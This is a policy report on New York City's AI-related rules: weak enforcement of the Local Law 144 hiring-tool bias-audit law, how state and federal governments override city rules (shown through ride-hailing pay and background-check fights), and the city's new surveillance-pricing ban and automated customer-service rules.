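None of these studies documents a vendor changing its software after a bad audit, or an applicant using a notice to avoid a tool or ask for a different process. This is weak evidence that neither happened, because the researchers worked mostly from public documents and companies have little reason to announce that they fixed a biased tool. The count by Gerchick and colleagues also stops in November 2024, though *Applied and Filtered* still relied on it in August 2026.

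It was often hard to tell from the yearly audits whether a tool had improved. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, so they could not have shown an improvement. Others used newer data but did not identify the version of the tool, so readers could not tell whether the software had changed or only the applicants. Employers and auditors sometimes posted the new report at the old web address, erasing the earlier results. The researchers had to save their own copies, and they dropped one report from their data because it disappeared before they had saved it.

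One company in the Cornell survey reported the clearest change on record. It said that it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but has stopped using them, or chosen not to use them, for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. That could help or hurt applicants, depending on whether the software or the recruiters are more biased. There is no way to compare the two, because the law does not require employers to publish impact ratios for decisions that people make.

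## How was the bias-audit law enforced?

Outsiders cannot tell why an employer has posted no audit, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can ask. Its commissioner can issue subpoenas, and Local Law 144 lets the agency look for violations without waiting for a complaint. The office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited DCWP's use of these powers from July 2023 to June 2025, the first two years of enforcement. In December 2025, it reported that the enforcement system was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients.

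### Two complaints in two years

DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 line. Operators correctly routed three of the 12 calls to DCWP, sent eight to the state labour department and told one caller to complain to the employer, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) by RiskTemplate, a company that sells compliance documents. Timko and Schmidt report that the city did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools and that DCWP's website did not explain how to file such a complaint.

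Misrouted calls explain little of the shortage of complaints, however. If real callers were misrouted as often as the testers, the two complaints received would mean that people tried to make about eight. That is still few, given that one hospital group alone had received hundreds of thousands of job applications in a year.

The bigger obstacle is that applicants cannot tell when an employer breaks the law, because an employer that skips the audit can also skip the notice. Complaints would therefore be rare even if most employers ignored the law.

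In June 2025, DCWP Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints and would keep to an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025). DCWP had held roundtables with auditors, businesses and civil-rights groups and sent information about the law to community organisations and other agencies. The Comptroller's staff judged this outreach minimal and noted that DCWP had never looked into why it received so few complaints.

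### Why one review found one problem and the other found 17

Without waiting for complaints, DCWP reviewed 32 companies that the Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) researchers had listed as having published bias audits. It found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

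DCWP did not use its formal procedure for such reviews, the "Enforcement Workbook". It also did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation on possible violations, although that office had advised it on writing the rules. A reviewer who only confirms that a recent report is online will pass nearly every company that has posted one. The ACLU-led team found that one auditor had generated the test scores at random. Detecting this requires a reviewer who reads the method and knows what it should look like. This difference in scrutiny probably accounts for most of the gap between the two reviews.

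The 17 were potential violations, and one company could account for several, so they do not show that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law. DCWP's rules give auditors wide discretion, so some practices that look poor may be legal. Nobody has determined how many of the 17 were actual violations, because DCWP did not agree to investigate them all.

Both reviews also began with companies that had published something, so the comparison left out employers that had posted nothing (the null-compliance cases). To look for those, the Comptroller's staff searched recent federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for vendors and employers that the law might cover. DCWP had not routinely followed up such leads.

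### What DCWP accepted and what it refused

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. The table groups the main recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt summarise them.

| Recommendation | DCWP's response |
|---|---|
| Explain clearly how to file a complaint, and train staff to route it | Accepted |
| Track each complaint from arrival to outcome | Accepted |
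| Consult the Office of Technology and Innovation and review audits more rigorously | Accepted |
| Check that employers repeat their audits every year | Accepted |
| Use interviews, demonstrations of the software and system documents in investigations | Accepted |
| Research why there are so few complaints | Declined |
| Set up a process to find violations without complaints | Declined |
| Fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found | Declined, though DCWP may review some |

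DCWP explained that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to go beyond a system based mainly on complaints. The second reason is somewhat persuasive. Mayuga had told the Council that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the de Blasio administration, under which the law passed, had given it no new resources to make up for that. Investigating whether a score outweighed every other factor in a hiring decision also takes more time than inspecting a shop.

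The first reason is much weaker because DCWP had hardly looked for violations. It had used few of its investigative tools, had received only two complaints, and then declined to find out why there were so few. The reforms it accepted will help applicants who already suspect a violation and improve its investigation of the cases that reach it, but they do little about employers that nobody reports.

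Checking for yearly audits may be the exception, although it can only catch employers that complied at least once. The ACLU-led team could not find a 2024 follow-up for nearly half of the 2023 reports. Some of those employers may have stopped using the software, but DCWP could write to them and ask.

### Enforcement under Samuel Levine

Since January 2026 DCWP has had a more combative commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among his early interests and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated employment decision tools.

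DCWP has more money for enforcement but has been slow to add staff. In March, Commissioner Levine told the Council that the agency had 425 staff and authority for 484 (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). A second *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), from the end of May, put the authorised number at 561, the highest in the agency's history, and the active number at 409, which left more than a quarter of the posts empty. Mayor Mamdani's budget adds 181 posts by the 2029 fiscal year, but Levine said the first 77 would go to carrying out major new laws.

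In the year before the March hearing, DCWP carried out more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations and won $47.5 million for consumers and workers. Levine's two statements list cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, a storage company, a solar firm and a used-car dealer, but neither mentions Local Law 144. Three of the cases were against employment agencies, which the law covers, but they concerned illegal advance fees charged to job-seekers.

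By December 2026, almost three and a half years after enforcement began, no fine or settlement under Local Law 144 was on the public record. Timko and Schmidt mention rare enforcement actions during the audit period, but DCWP kept few details and did not check whether the employers had fixed the problem.

RiskTemplate predicted in April that 2026 would be the year employers could no longer treat the law as optional, and DLA Piper also expected stricter enforcement. Both sell services to worried employers, and the public record does not yet support either prediction, though DCWP could have unannounced investigations under way. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, a report on a Council hearing in October, describes an AI strategy in which Levine stresses enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 is the most obvious one to start with.

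DCWP does not seem to be planning to rewrite the definition that lets employers decide whether the law covers their software. Its *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers the year to June 2027, lists planned changes to the chapter that contains the hiring-tool rules, but they concern hidden fees, subscriptions, tax preparers and funeral homes.

In May 2026 Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP. The office would run an online complaint portal, carry out public outreach and recommend enforcement, but could not impose penalties. The bill had seven sponsors that month and went to committee. It would fix the misrouted calls and give the work to people hired for it, which answers part of Mayuga's objection. The office would still depend heavily on complaints from people who cannot see the violations they are supposed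 to report.

DCWP had company records to work from in the case that DoorDash settled for $131.5 million. The agency starts without such records when it enforces Local Law 144, because employers do not have to file their audits or any hiring data with the city.

### What it costs to ignore the law

An employer deciding whether to comply can compare the price of an audit with the fine it expects to pay. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, points out that the law doesn't cap total fines. The maximum for one violation that continues for a year is $500 for the first day plus $1,500 for each of the other 364 days, or $546,500.

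Suppose an independent audit costs $20,000. The price varies with the tool and the data, and an employer whose vendor has already paid for an audit may spend almost nothing. The table multiplies the maximum fine by different probabilities that DCWP finds the violation and imposes the full penalty within a year.

| Chance of the maximum fine | Expected fine | Compared with a $20,000 audit |
|---|---|---|
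| 1 in 1,000 | $547 | Much cheaper to ignore the law |
| 1 in 100 | $5,465 | Cheaper to ignore the law |
| 1 in 27 | $20,241 | About equal |
| 1 in 10 | $54,650 | Cheaper to comply |

No fines have been recorded, so the top row is closest to experience, and even it may overstate the risk. The break-even chance is also higher if the city seeks less than the maximum. At the minimum of $500 a day for repeat violations, a year's fines come to about $182,000, and the audit is cheaper only if an employer expects more than an 11 percent chance of paying them.

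A bad audit result makes complying more expensive. If a discrimination suit would cost the employer $1 million, and publishing a low impact ratio raises the yearly chance of a suit by two percentage points, publishing adds $20,000 in expected costs. That brings the cost of complying to $40,000 and doubles the break-even chance of the maximum fine to about 7 percent. Employers with the worst tools therefore have the most reason not to publish.

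The calculation assumes one violation a day, not one for each applicant who received no notice. It also leaves out some reasons to comply. An employer that never audits its software remains liable if the software discriminates, and the number of people with a claim grows with every round of hiring. To reduce this risk, DLA Piper suggests having lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege and fixing any gaps before a regulator finds them. But an employer can do that without publishing anything, so the public may learn nothing from it.

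Raising the chance of detection would probably do more than raising the fine. If DCWP investigated one in ten covered employers each year and fined violators the maximum, the expected fine would exceed the $40,000 cost of complying with a bad result. Nobody knows how many employers the law covers. If it covered 1,000, DCWP would have to carry out 100 more investigations a year, adding 8 percent to the 1,230 it carried out in a year. These would be harder than most, because DCWP would have to find out how each employer used its software. But the agency has already agreed to use interviews and demonstrations to do this, and it could begin cheaply by sending letters to a random sample of large employers.

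### What a discrimination suit can reach

The largest legal threat to hiring software has come from an applicant's lawsuit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California in 2023, after employers that used its system had rejected him more than 100 times. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In 2024 the judge allowed the suit to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 let the age claims go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide.

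*Mobley v. Workday* can address several things that Local Law 144 cannot. The lawsuit targets the vendor, whereas the city's duties fall on employers and employment agencies. It covers age and disability, which the bias audit leaves out, and it does not depend on whether a score outweighed every other factor in a decision. A court can also order Workday to hand over internal evidence, change its software and compensate rejected applicants, whereas New York's fines would go to the city.

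But a lawsuit is slow, and Mobley's was still testing the limits of vendors' liability after more than three years, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff who suspects the software. Another case Mills describes, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, could make this easier. The dispute is over whether software that scores applicants falls under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that gives people rights over background reports used in hiring. If it does, vendors and employers would have disclosure duties that do not depend on a city agency or on New York's narrow definition.

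Federal policy has moved the other way. Much of the case against hiring software rests on disparate impact, the principle that a neutral-looking method can be illegal if it rejects one group far more often and the employer cannot justify it by the needs of the job. Federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that enforcing this principle contradicts Title VII, so applicants have little reason to expect federal agencies to bring such cases for them.

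The memo does not stop private suits. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. Mobley's nationwide age claims rest on a separate statute. An applicant can still cite a posted ratio of 0.7 in court or before the city's Commission on Human Rights. But the government is withdrawing the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, so the applicant will have to do more to persuade either body that the ratio matters.

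## What happens when a state or national government overrides a city?

Local Law 144 has had little effect partly because the city seldom enforces it, but a state or national government can cancel even a well-enforced city rule. Such preemption has been common in ride-hailing. By the summer of 2017, 41 states besides Texas had comprehensive ride-hailing laws, according to The Texas Tribune.

Preemption can leave residents with more protection than the city gave them, less protection, or none. The higher government's law may set a floor, a minimum that cities and states can exceed, as the federal minimum wage does, or a ceiling that they cannot exceed.

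### Austin and the fingerprint checks

In December 2015 Austin's council required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint background checks. Uber and Lyft wanted to keep checking drivers by name, which lets new drivers start sooner. They forced a referendum, spent more than $8 million on the campaign and said they would leave if they lost. On May 7, 2016, 56 percent of voters rejected the companies' measure, Proposition 1 (Dawid 2017, *State Legislation Forces Austin to Lift Ban on Lyft and Uber*). Both companies shut down in the city two days later.

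The threat had not swayed Austin's voters, so the companies pressed the state for a single set of rules. Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 100 on May 29, 2017. At the ceremony he called Austin's rules "heavy-handed", according to the local radio station KUT. San Antonio Report (2017) wrote that Uber and Lyft planned to resume service in Austin that day, and that Lyft said it would return to Houston two days later.

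According to Next City, the new Texas law requires a ride-hailing company to get a state permit, pay $5,000 a year and run local, state and national criminal checks on its drivers annually, but not to fingerprint them. The law, *H.B. No. 100*, still lets cities apply traffic rules to ride-hailing cars if they treat other vehicles the same way.

Drivers got the two largest companies back and no longer had to give fingerprints, but their legal position weakened. The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips told companies they could ensure that drivers counted as independent contractors by following "some very simple steps". Contractor status makes it much harder for a driver to claim the minimum wage or overtime.

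Neither Austin's rule nor the state's set drivers' pay, and competition pushed fares down. RideAustin, a non-profit that had operated under the city's rules while Uber and Lyft were away, cut its fares to 99 cents a mile and 20 cents a minute. Uber and Lyft charged $1 a mile and 20 cents a minute, so a passenger travelling 7.5 miles in 30 minutes paid $13.50 for distance and time. Less than two years later, New York's formula guaranteed a driver about $23 for the same trip. A Texas city cannot adopt that formula, because House Bill 100 lets only the state regulate ride-hailing.

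### Minneapolis and the pay ordinance

In May 2023 Governor Tim Walz vetoed a statewide pay bill for ride-hailing drivers after Uber threatened to cut its service in Minnesota, and the state commissioned a study instead. In March 2024 the Minneapolis city council voted to require at least $1.40 a mile and $0.51 a minute, and overrode a veto by Mayor Jacob Frey.

Uber and Lyft said they would stop operating on May 1. Uber's threat covered the whole Twin Cities area, including suburbs and an airport outside the council's control. The council postponed the ordinance until July 1, partly to give new companies time to start.

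The state's study, by James Parrott and Michael Reich, the economists behind New York's formula, appeared the day after the council's first vote. They calculated that $0.89 a mile and $0.49 a minute would let an average driver earn Minneapolis's minimum wage of $15.57 an hour after expenses. The council had therefore set its rates well above what the minimum wage required, which gave the companies a fair argument against the amount, though not against having a minimum rate.

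In May 2024 the legislature passed a statewide minimum of $1.28 a mile and $0.31 a minute, with at least $5 for any trip, and barred cities from setting their own rates. Uber and Lyft agreed to stay. The table applies each set of rates to two trips, one in slow traffic and one mostly on faster roads.

| Rates | Per mile | Per minute | 7.5 miles in 30 minutes | 12 miles in 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
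| Minneapolis ordinance | $1.40 | $0.51 | $25.80 | $29.55 |
| Parrott and Reich's study | $0.89 | $0.49 | $21.38 | $22.93 |
| Minnesota law | $1.28 | $0.31 | $18.90 | $23.11 |

The state's minimum pay is 27 percent lower than the city's on the slow trip and 22 percent lower on the fast one. It is also below the study's rates on any trip slower than about 28 miles an hour, which includes most driving in central Minneapolis. The state law gave drivers in the rest of Minnesota their first legal minimum, and it gave all drivers injury insurance and a way to appeal when a company removed them from the app.

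Minneapolis's ordinance never took effect, so nobody knows whether Uber and Lyft would have left or how quickly competitors would have replaced them. The companies' earlier departure from Austin made the threat believable. But they have stayed in New York since 2019 despite a more demanding pay rule, probably because drivers there complete more than 20 million trips a month. A threat to leave is stronger in a smaller market, where the company has less to lose. In Minneapolis the threat mainly influenced state lawmakers, many of whose constituents would have lost the service but could not vote in city elections.

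### States that copied the pay formula

Preemption can also spread a city's idea. After New York adopted its pay formula, Seattle hired Parrott and Reich, and from January 2021 it required companies to pay drivers at least $1.33 per mile and $0.56 per minute with a passenger. As in New York, these rates were high enough to cover some of drivers' time and mileage without a passenger.

In 2022 Washington State passed a ride-hailing law that Uber, Lyft and the drivers' Teamsters-affiliated union all supported. It kept Seattle's rates, by then $1.38 a mile and $0.59 a minute, and set lower rates of $1.17 and $0.34 for the rest of the state. The 7.5-mile trip paid $28.05 in Seattle and $18.98 elsewhere. The law also gave drivers paid sick leave and workers' compensation. The companies no longer faced the prospect of a different law in each city, and cities lost the power to set drivers' pay.

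Minnesota's law is related, since its lawmakers worked from a study by the same economists. Neither state adopted New York's yearly recalculation of rates from utilization, so companies in those two states had no reason to lock drivers out to keep the next year's rate down.

But their fixed rates, like New York's now, don't make up for longer waits between passengers, and neither state caps the number of vehicles as New York City does. A Minnesota driver who averages 20 miles an hour with passengers is guaranteed $22.10 an hour before expenses if they carry passengers half the time, but only $17.68 if they carry them 40 percent of the time.

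### Why the hiring law has not spread

Legislators in New Jersey and New York State have drafted bills based on New York City's Local Law 144 that tried to fix weaknesses in it. New Jersey's Assembly Bill 4909, introduced in December 2022, would have barred vendors from selling an automated employment decision tool in the state unless it had passed through a bias audit in the past year, and the price would have had to include later yearly audits. New York State's Assembly Bill 567, from 2023, kept the duty on employers but would have required them to send a summary of their yearly analysis to the state labour department. This would have given the state a list of employers using the tools, which New York City still lacks. New Jersey's bill lapsed when the legislative session ended in January 2024, and New York's did not pass in its session.

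The states that did pass laws took other approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on any group protected by its human rights law, including older and disabled people. Employers must tell workers and applicants that they use AI, but they don't have to audit it. Applicants in Illinois have a clearer right to challenge a biased result than they would under New York City's law, but they have no published impact ratios to use as evidence.

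Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many of the safety and testing requirements.

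The pay formula probably spread because New York could show first-year results and specific numbers for other places to adapt. Local Law 144 has produced few published audits and no recorded fines, so other legislators have little evidence to cite.

### The attempts in Congress

The broadest threat to local AI rules came from the US House of Representatives, which in May 2025 passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium applied to states and their "political subdivisions", which include cities and counties. It also covered "automated decision systems", defined in nearly the same words that New York City's Local Law 144 uses for automated employment decision tools, so it would almost certainly have blocked enforcement of that law. The Senate made the proposal a condition on broadband grants, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it,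 according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

Republican leaders tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). A letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) opposed adding to the annual defence bill a moratorium that it described as a ban on state and local governments enforcing their own AI laws. Congress left the moratorium out of the final bill.

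Later proposals have been narrower. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state and local laws on AI development for three years. Critics objected that it would make federal rules a limit on regulation rather than a minimum standard, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

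The two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, and the House sent it to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would regulate companies that train the largest AI models, those requiring more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the bill, states and their political subdivisions could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, as well as rules for companies that use AI rather than develop it.

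In November Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that are more protective. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the proposal's chances.

### The executive order and the courts

President Trump issued an executive order after Congress declined to act. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated December 11, directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days and to make states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money.

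The Justice Department announced the task force in January 2026. As of late March, more than two weeks after the deadline, Commerce had not published its list (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. To do that, the administration needs a statute from Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

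The courts have not settled this question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the law before any judge ruled. The suits may have added to the pressure to replace it, although Colorado had already postponed the law once.

The department then backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on software that generates fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The challenge is based on free speech, so even a win for xAI would not establish that federal AI policy overrides state law.

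As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly preempts state or local AI laws. The threat to a city comes from possible lawsuits and bills that have not passed.

### Which city rules could federal law reach?

The executive order mentions state laws but not city laws. That omission offers cities little protection in court, because the Supreme Court held in a 1985 case about a Florida county's blood-plasma rules that federal law can preempt local ordinances just as it can state laws. It is less clear whether the order's funding penalty covers city laws. If the Commerce Department counted local rules against the state, New York State might lose broadband money over a city law, which would give the legislature a reason to preempt that law.

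Pay rules are the safest of New York's three measures from being overridden, because they regulate labour rather than AI itself. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which sets out what the administration wants from Congress, would let states enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI companies.

That phrase may protect less than it appears to. Lawfare points out that lawyers sometimes use it only for laws that don't deliberately target a particular field. The pay formula applies to two ride-hailing companies, which a hostile court might call targeting. Still, the formula targets an industry, and neither the framework nor the FRONTIER Act is aimed at labour standards in ride-hailing. A state legislature is the more realistic threat to pay rules.

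Short-term rental rules are almost as safe. Local Law 18 enforces limits on the use of homes, and a booking site would have the same duty to check registration numbers if a person did the checking. The framework would preserve state zoning laws, but only for deciding where companies can put AI infrastructure, so that exception does not protect rental rules. The sites' stronger federal arguments have been about internet immunity and data searches, and courts have already considered them.

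Hiring rules are the most exposed to being overridden, because Local Law 144 applies only when an employer uses software. The framework would stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it. An employer can legally reject applicants without a bias audit if a person reads their CVs, but needs an audit if a covered program does. Congress or a court would have to decide whether one audit a year is an "undue" burden.

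The executive order also directs Commerce to look for laws that force companies using AI to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. Local Law 144 could be a target because it works almost entirely by requiring disclosure. The city could answer that the law requires employers to disclose only facts and figures and does not make them change their software or hire anyone.

The FRONTIER Act would probably not override Local Law 144, because the city puts the duty on employers, who use the tools, and the audits concern bias rather than catastrophic risk. Moving the duty to vendors, as New Jersey's bill did, might make the law work better, but would also make the law a little easier to challenge if courts read "developer" broadly.

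### One rule or many

In *Governor Abbott Signs Bill Ending Local Regulations Of Transportation Network Companies* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2017), Abbott said a "patchwork quilt" of local rules in Texas was forcing businesses out. The White House order makes the same complaint about 50 state regimes and stresses the burden on start-ups. If every large city also wrote its own AI law, a company could face hundreds of them.

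The strength of the objection that rules differ between cities depends on what the rules require. Different pay rates cost a platform little to administer, since its software already charges different fares in different places. City boundaries do cause some trouble, and DoorDash listed deliveries that crossed the New York City line among the reasons for its payment errors. But Uber and Lyft would have objected to paying drivers $1.40 a mile in Minneapolis even if every city had required the same rate, because the expense was the pay itself.

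The complaint is stronger for hiring software. A national employer may have to work out several definitions of a covered tool, and smaller firms are less able to afford lawyers. One company in the Cornell survey avoided the problem by not using automated hiring tools for New York City jobs. The case for a single rule is stronger still for training large AI models, because a developer cannot sensibly train a separate model for each city. Few cities have tried to regulate that training. Rep. Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to give developers "clear rules of the road."

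Cities argue that the harms are local. Rent, traffic and wages differ between Minneapolis and a small town, and so does the pay a driver needs. A state law can account for these differences without each city having its own law. Washington's statute sets one rate for Seattle and another for the rest of the state, while Minnesota's lawmakers chose a single rate.

The cities' better argument is that higher governments have often acted only after a city did. Washington's and Minnesota's pay laws followed city ordinances. Minnesota's passed a year after the governor vetoed an earlier bill, when no city ordinance was putting pressure on the state. There is no national standard for hiring tools, so a moratorium like the one the House passed in 2025 would have removed New York's weak audit rule without replacing it.

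The National Association of Counties supports a federal framework that clarifies liability and protects consumers, but wants it to work with local governments, according to Dowdall in *White House sends legislative recommendations on national AI policy framework to Congress*. Trahan's floor would come closest to what the association wants, but someone would still have to decide which of two laws is "more protective". That isn't obvious for hiring tools, because New York City requires a published audit but no action on bad results, while Illinois forbids discriminatory results but requires no audit.

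## Can a city oversee AI products and its own use of AI?

No federal statute yet stops cities from regulating how companies use AI. New York City spent much of 2026 extending its consumer law to software that sets prices and answers customers' questions. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which has struggled to enforce the bias-audit law, would enforce these rules too.

### The ban on personalised pricing

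On November 12, 2026 the City Council voted 44 to 5 for a bill that bans "surveillance pricing". The term covers any price set wholly or partly by an algorithm that uses personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing. The bill was still awaiting the mayor's decision in early December, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026). Mayor Mamdani has praised it, and a Council bill becomes law after 30 days even without the mayor's signature. The ban takes effect a year after that, so companies probably have until about December 2027 to comply.

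Personal data means anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular customer or device, according to *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026), an explainer by the news site anoni.net. The definition excludes location data that customers supply themselves, if the company uses it to calculate trip and delivery fees or gauge local supply and demand.

The ban would stop Uber from charging a passenger in Queens more than others because her data suggested a medical emergency, an example the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used in August in a draft policy on personalised pricing. Uber could still charge more for a longer ride or at rush hour, and the ban would not cap fares, which the city has never regulated. Uber, Lyft, Target, Instacart and several airlines have faced scrutiny over personalised pricing, and many of the companies deny using it, as Kim (2026) reported in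 *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*.

The bill lets a shop reward members of a loyalty scheme for what they have bought, provided they chose to join and the shop does not combine their purchase history with other personal data. The shop can also charge veterans or teachers less, but only if they volunteer their status, because the shop may not infer it. Insurance and prices based on credit reports are exempt.

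It is unclear how common personalised pricing is. The Council cited an investigation in which a television on Target's app cost $499.99 or $599.99 depending on where the customer was. In another investigation it cited, a large grocery-delivery platform's experiments produced price differences of up to 23 percent between individuals. The ban may have a gap in cases like the television's, because a retailer could argue that it used a customer's location to gauge local demand, although the exception covers only locations that customers provide.

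A customer usually sees only one price, so a violation is almost as hard to notice as an unaudited hiring tool. The bill lets people who shop in the city ask what personal data a business considered in setting a price, and how. This will help them understand lawful discounts, but it is less useful for detecting violations, because a company breaking the ban would have to admit it in its reply. DCWP could find violations more effectively by having two testers with different browsing histories buy the same item at the same moment, or by subpoenaing pricing records for its data division to analyse.

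The maximum fine of $1,000 applies to each transaction, so 10,000 transactions at unlawful prices could cost a company $10 million. A business with fewer than 15 locations nationwide that operates mainly from premises in the city can avoid a fine for its first violation by fixing it and refunding customers within 30 days.

Levine, the DCWP commissioner, supported the ban at a Council hearing in June but asked that customers also have the right to sue. The bill that passed leaves enforcement to DCWP.

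Business groups mainly objected that the city was duplicating the state. In June the state legislature passed its own ban, which needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature and would take effect 180 days after becoming law, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026). If she signs it by the end of December, it will take effect about five months before the city's. The Partnership for New York City (2026) pointed out that the two bills define the practice differently and allow different discounts. It warned that companies might face legal action from both governments over the same price, and would drop personalised discounts to be safe. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, made a similar argument.

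If the state's ban takes effect, the city's ban will mostly add a second enforcer. That could still help, since a state attorney general has many other cases to bring. The warning about discounts is weaker because the bill protects the common kinds of discount. However, a shop that emails coupons based on a customer's browsing elsewhere would probably have to stop doing so.

The FTC's draft would require disclosure instead of a ban, and New York State has required retailers to disclose personalised pricing since November 2025, according to PYMNTS's *NY Becomes First State to Implement Law Regulating Algorithmic Pricing by Retailers* (2025). Disclosure rules can achieve little when nobody checks who is disclosing, as the bias-audit law shows, though a ban would do no better without checks.

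Seattle enacted a similar ban in October 2026. Grace Gedye, a Consumer Reports analyst who worked on the New York bill, said that companies that have to change their pricing for the city may do so nationwide (Smalley 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). They may instead change it only where they must, as one employer did with its hiring tools.

### Chatbots and "unconscionable" practices

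In October DCWP proposed a rule on automated customer service that would cover ordinary phone menus as well as AI chatbots. Companies would have to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a person, and failing to do so would be a deceptive trade practice, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. Customers could choose to speak to a person. The system would have to help them in a "reasonable and timely manner", without giving wrong answers or repeatedly sending them back to menus that don't address their question (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The city is taking comments until December.

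This rule would be much easier to enforce than the bias-audit law, because inspectors can pose as customers. They can open a company's chat window, ask for a refund and time how long it takes to reach a person. Proactive enforcement would not require the company's records or a machine learning expert. Judging whether an answer was "reasonable" would be harder.

DCWP can already act against some chatbots. It has sued CarGurus, a car-comparison site, over junk fees, false advertising and a chatbot that it considers misleading, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). The city's Consumer Protection Law bans "deceptive or unconscionable" trade practices, and the agency can challenge a deceptive practice as soon as it finds one.

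But a chatbot can be truthful and still wear customers down until they give up on a refund. DCWP might call that unconscionable, though WilmerHale explains that the agency must complete a rulemaking before challenging a practice on that ground. It has to publish a proposal, take comments and adopt a final rule, which takes at least 90 days according to Newsroom America's *NYC Expands Power to Target "Unconscionable" Business Practices* (2026).

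The city's "click-to-cancel" rule, which makes it easier to end subscriptions, took much longer than that to come into force, even though the proposal mirrored existing state law (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). DCWP published the proposal on April 8, 2026, according to City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani, Commissioner Levine Announce First-In-The-Nation Municipal “Click to Cancel” Rule* (2026). It adopted the final version on July 10, according to NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Mamdani Administration Announces Landmark Consumer Protection Rules to Ban Subscription Traps* (2026). It announced that the rule was in effect in late October, about six months after publishing the proposal, which is long enough for a company to redesign its software several times.

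The Unconscionable Consumer Abuse Prevention (UNCAP) Act, which Council Member Chi Ossé introduced on November 12, would let DCWP challenge a practice without first making a rule. The practice would have to unfairly exploit customers' lack of knowledge or ability, or charge them far more than the value they receive. The Council has not passed the bill.

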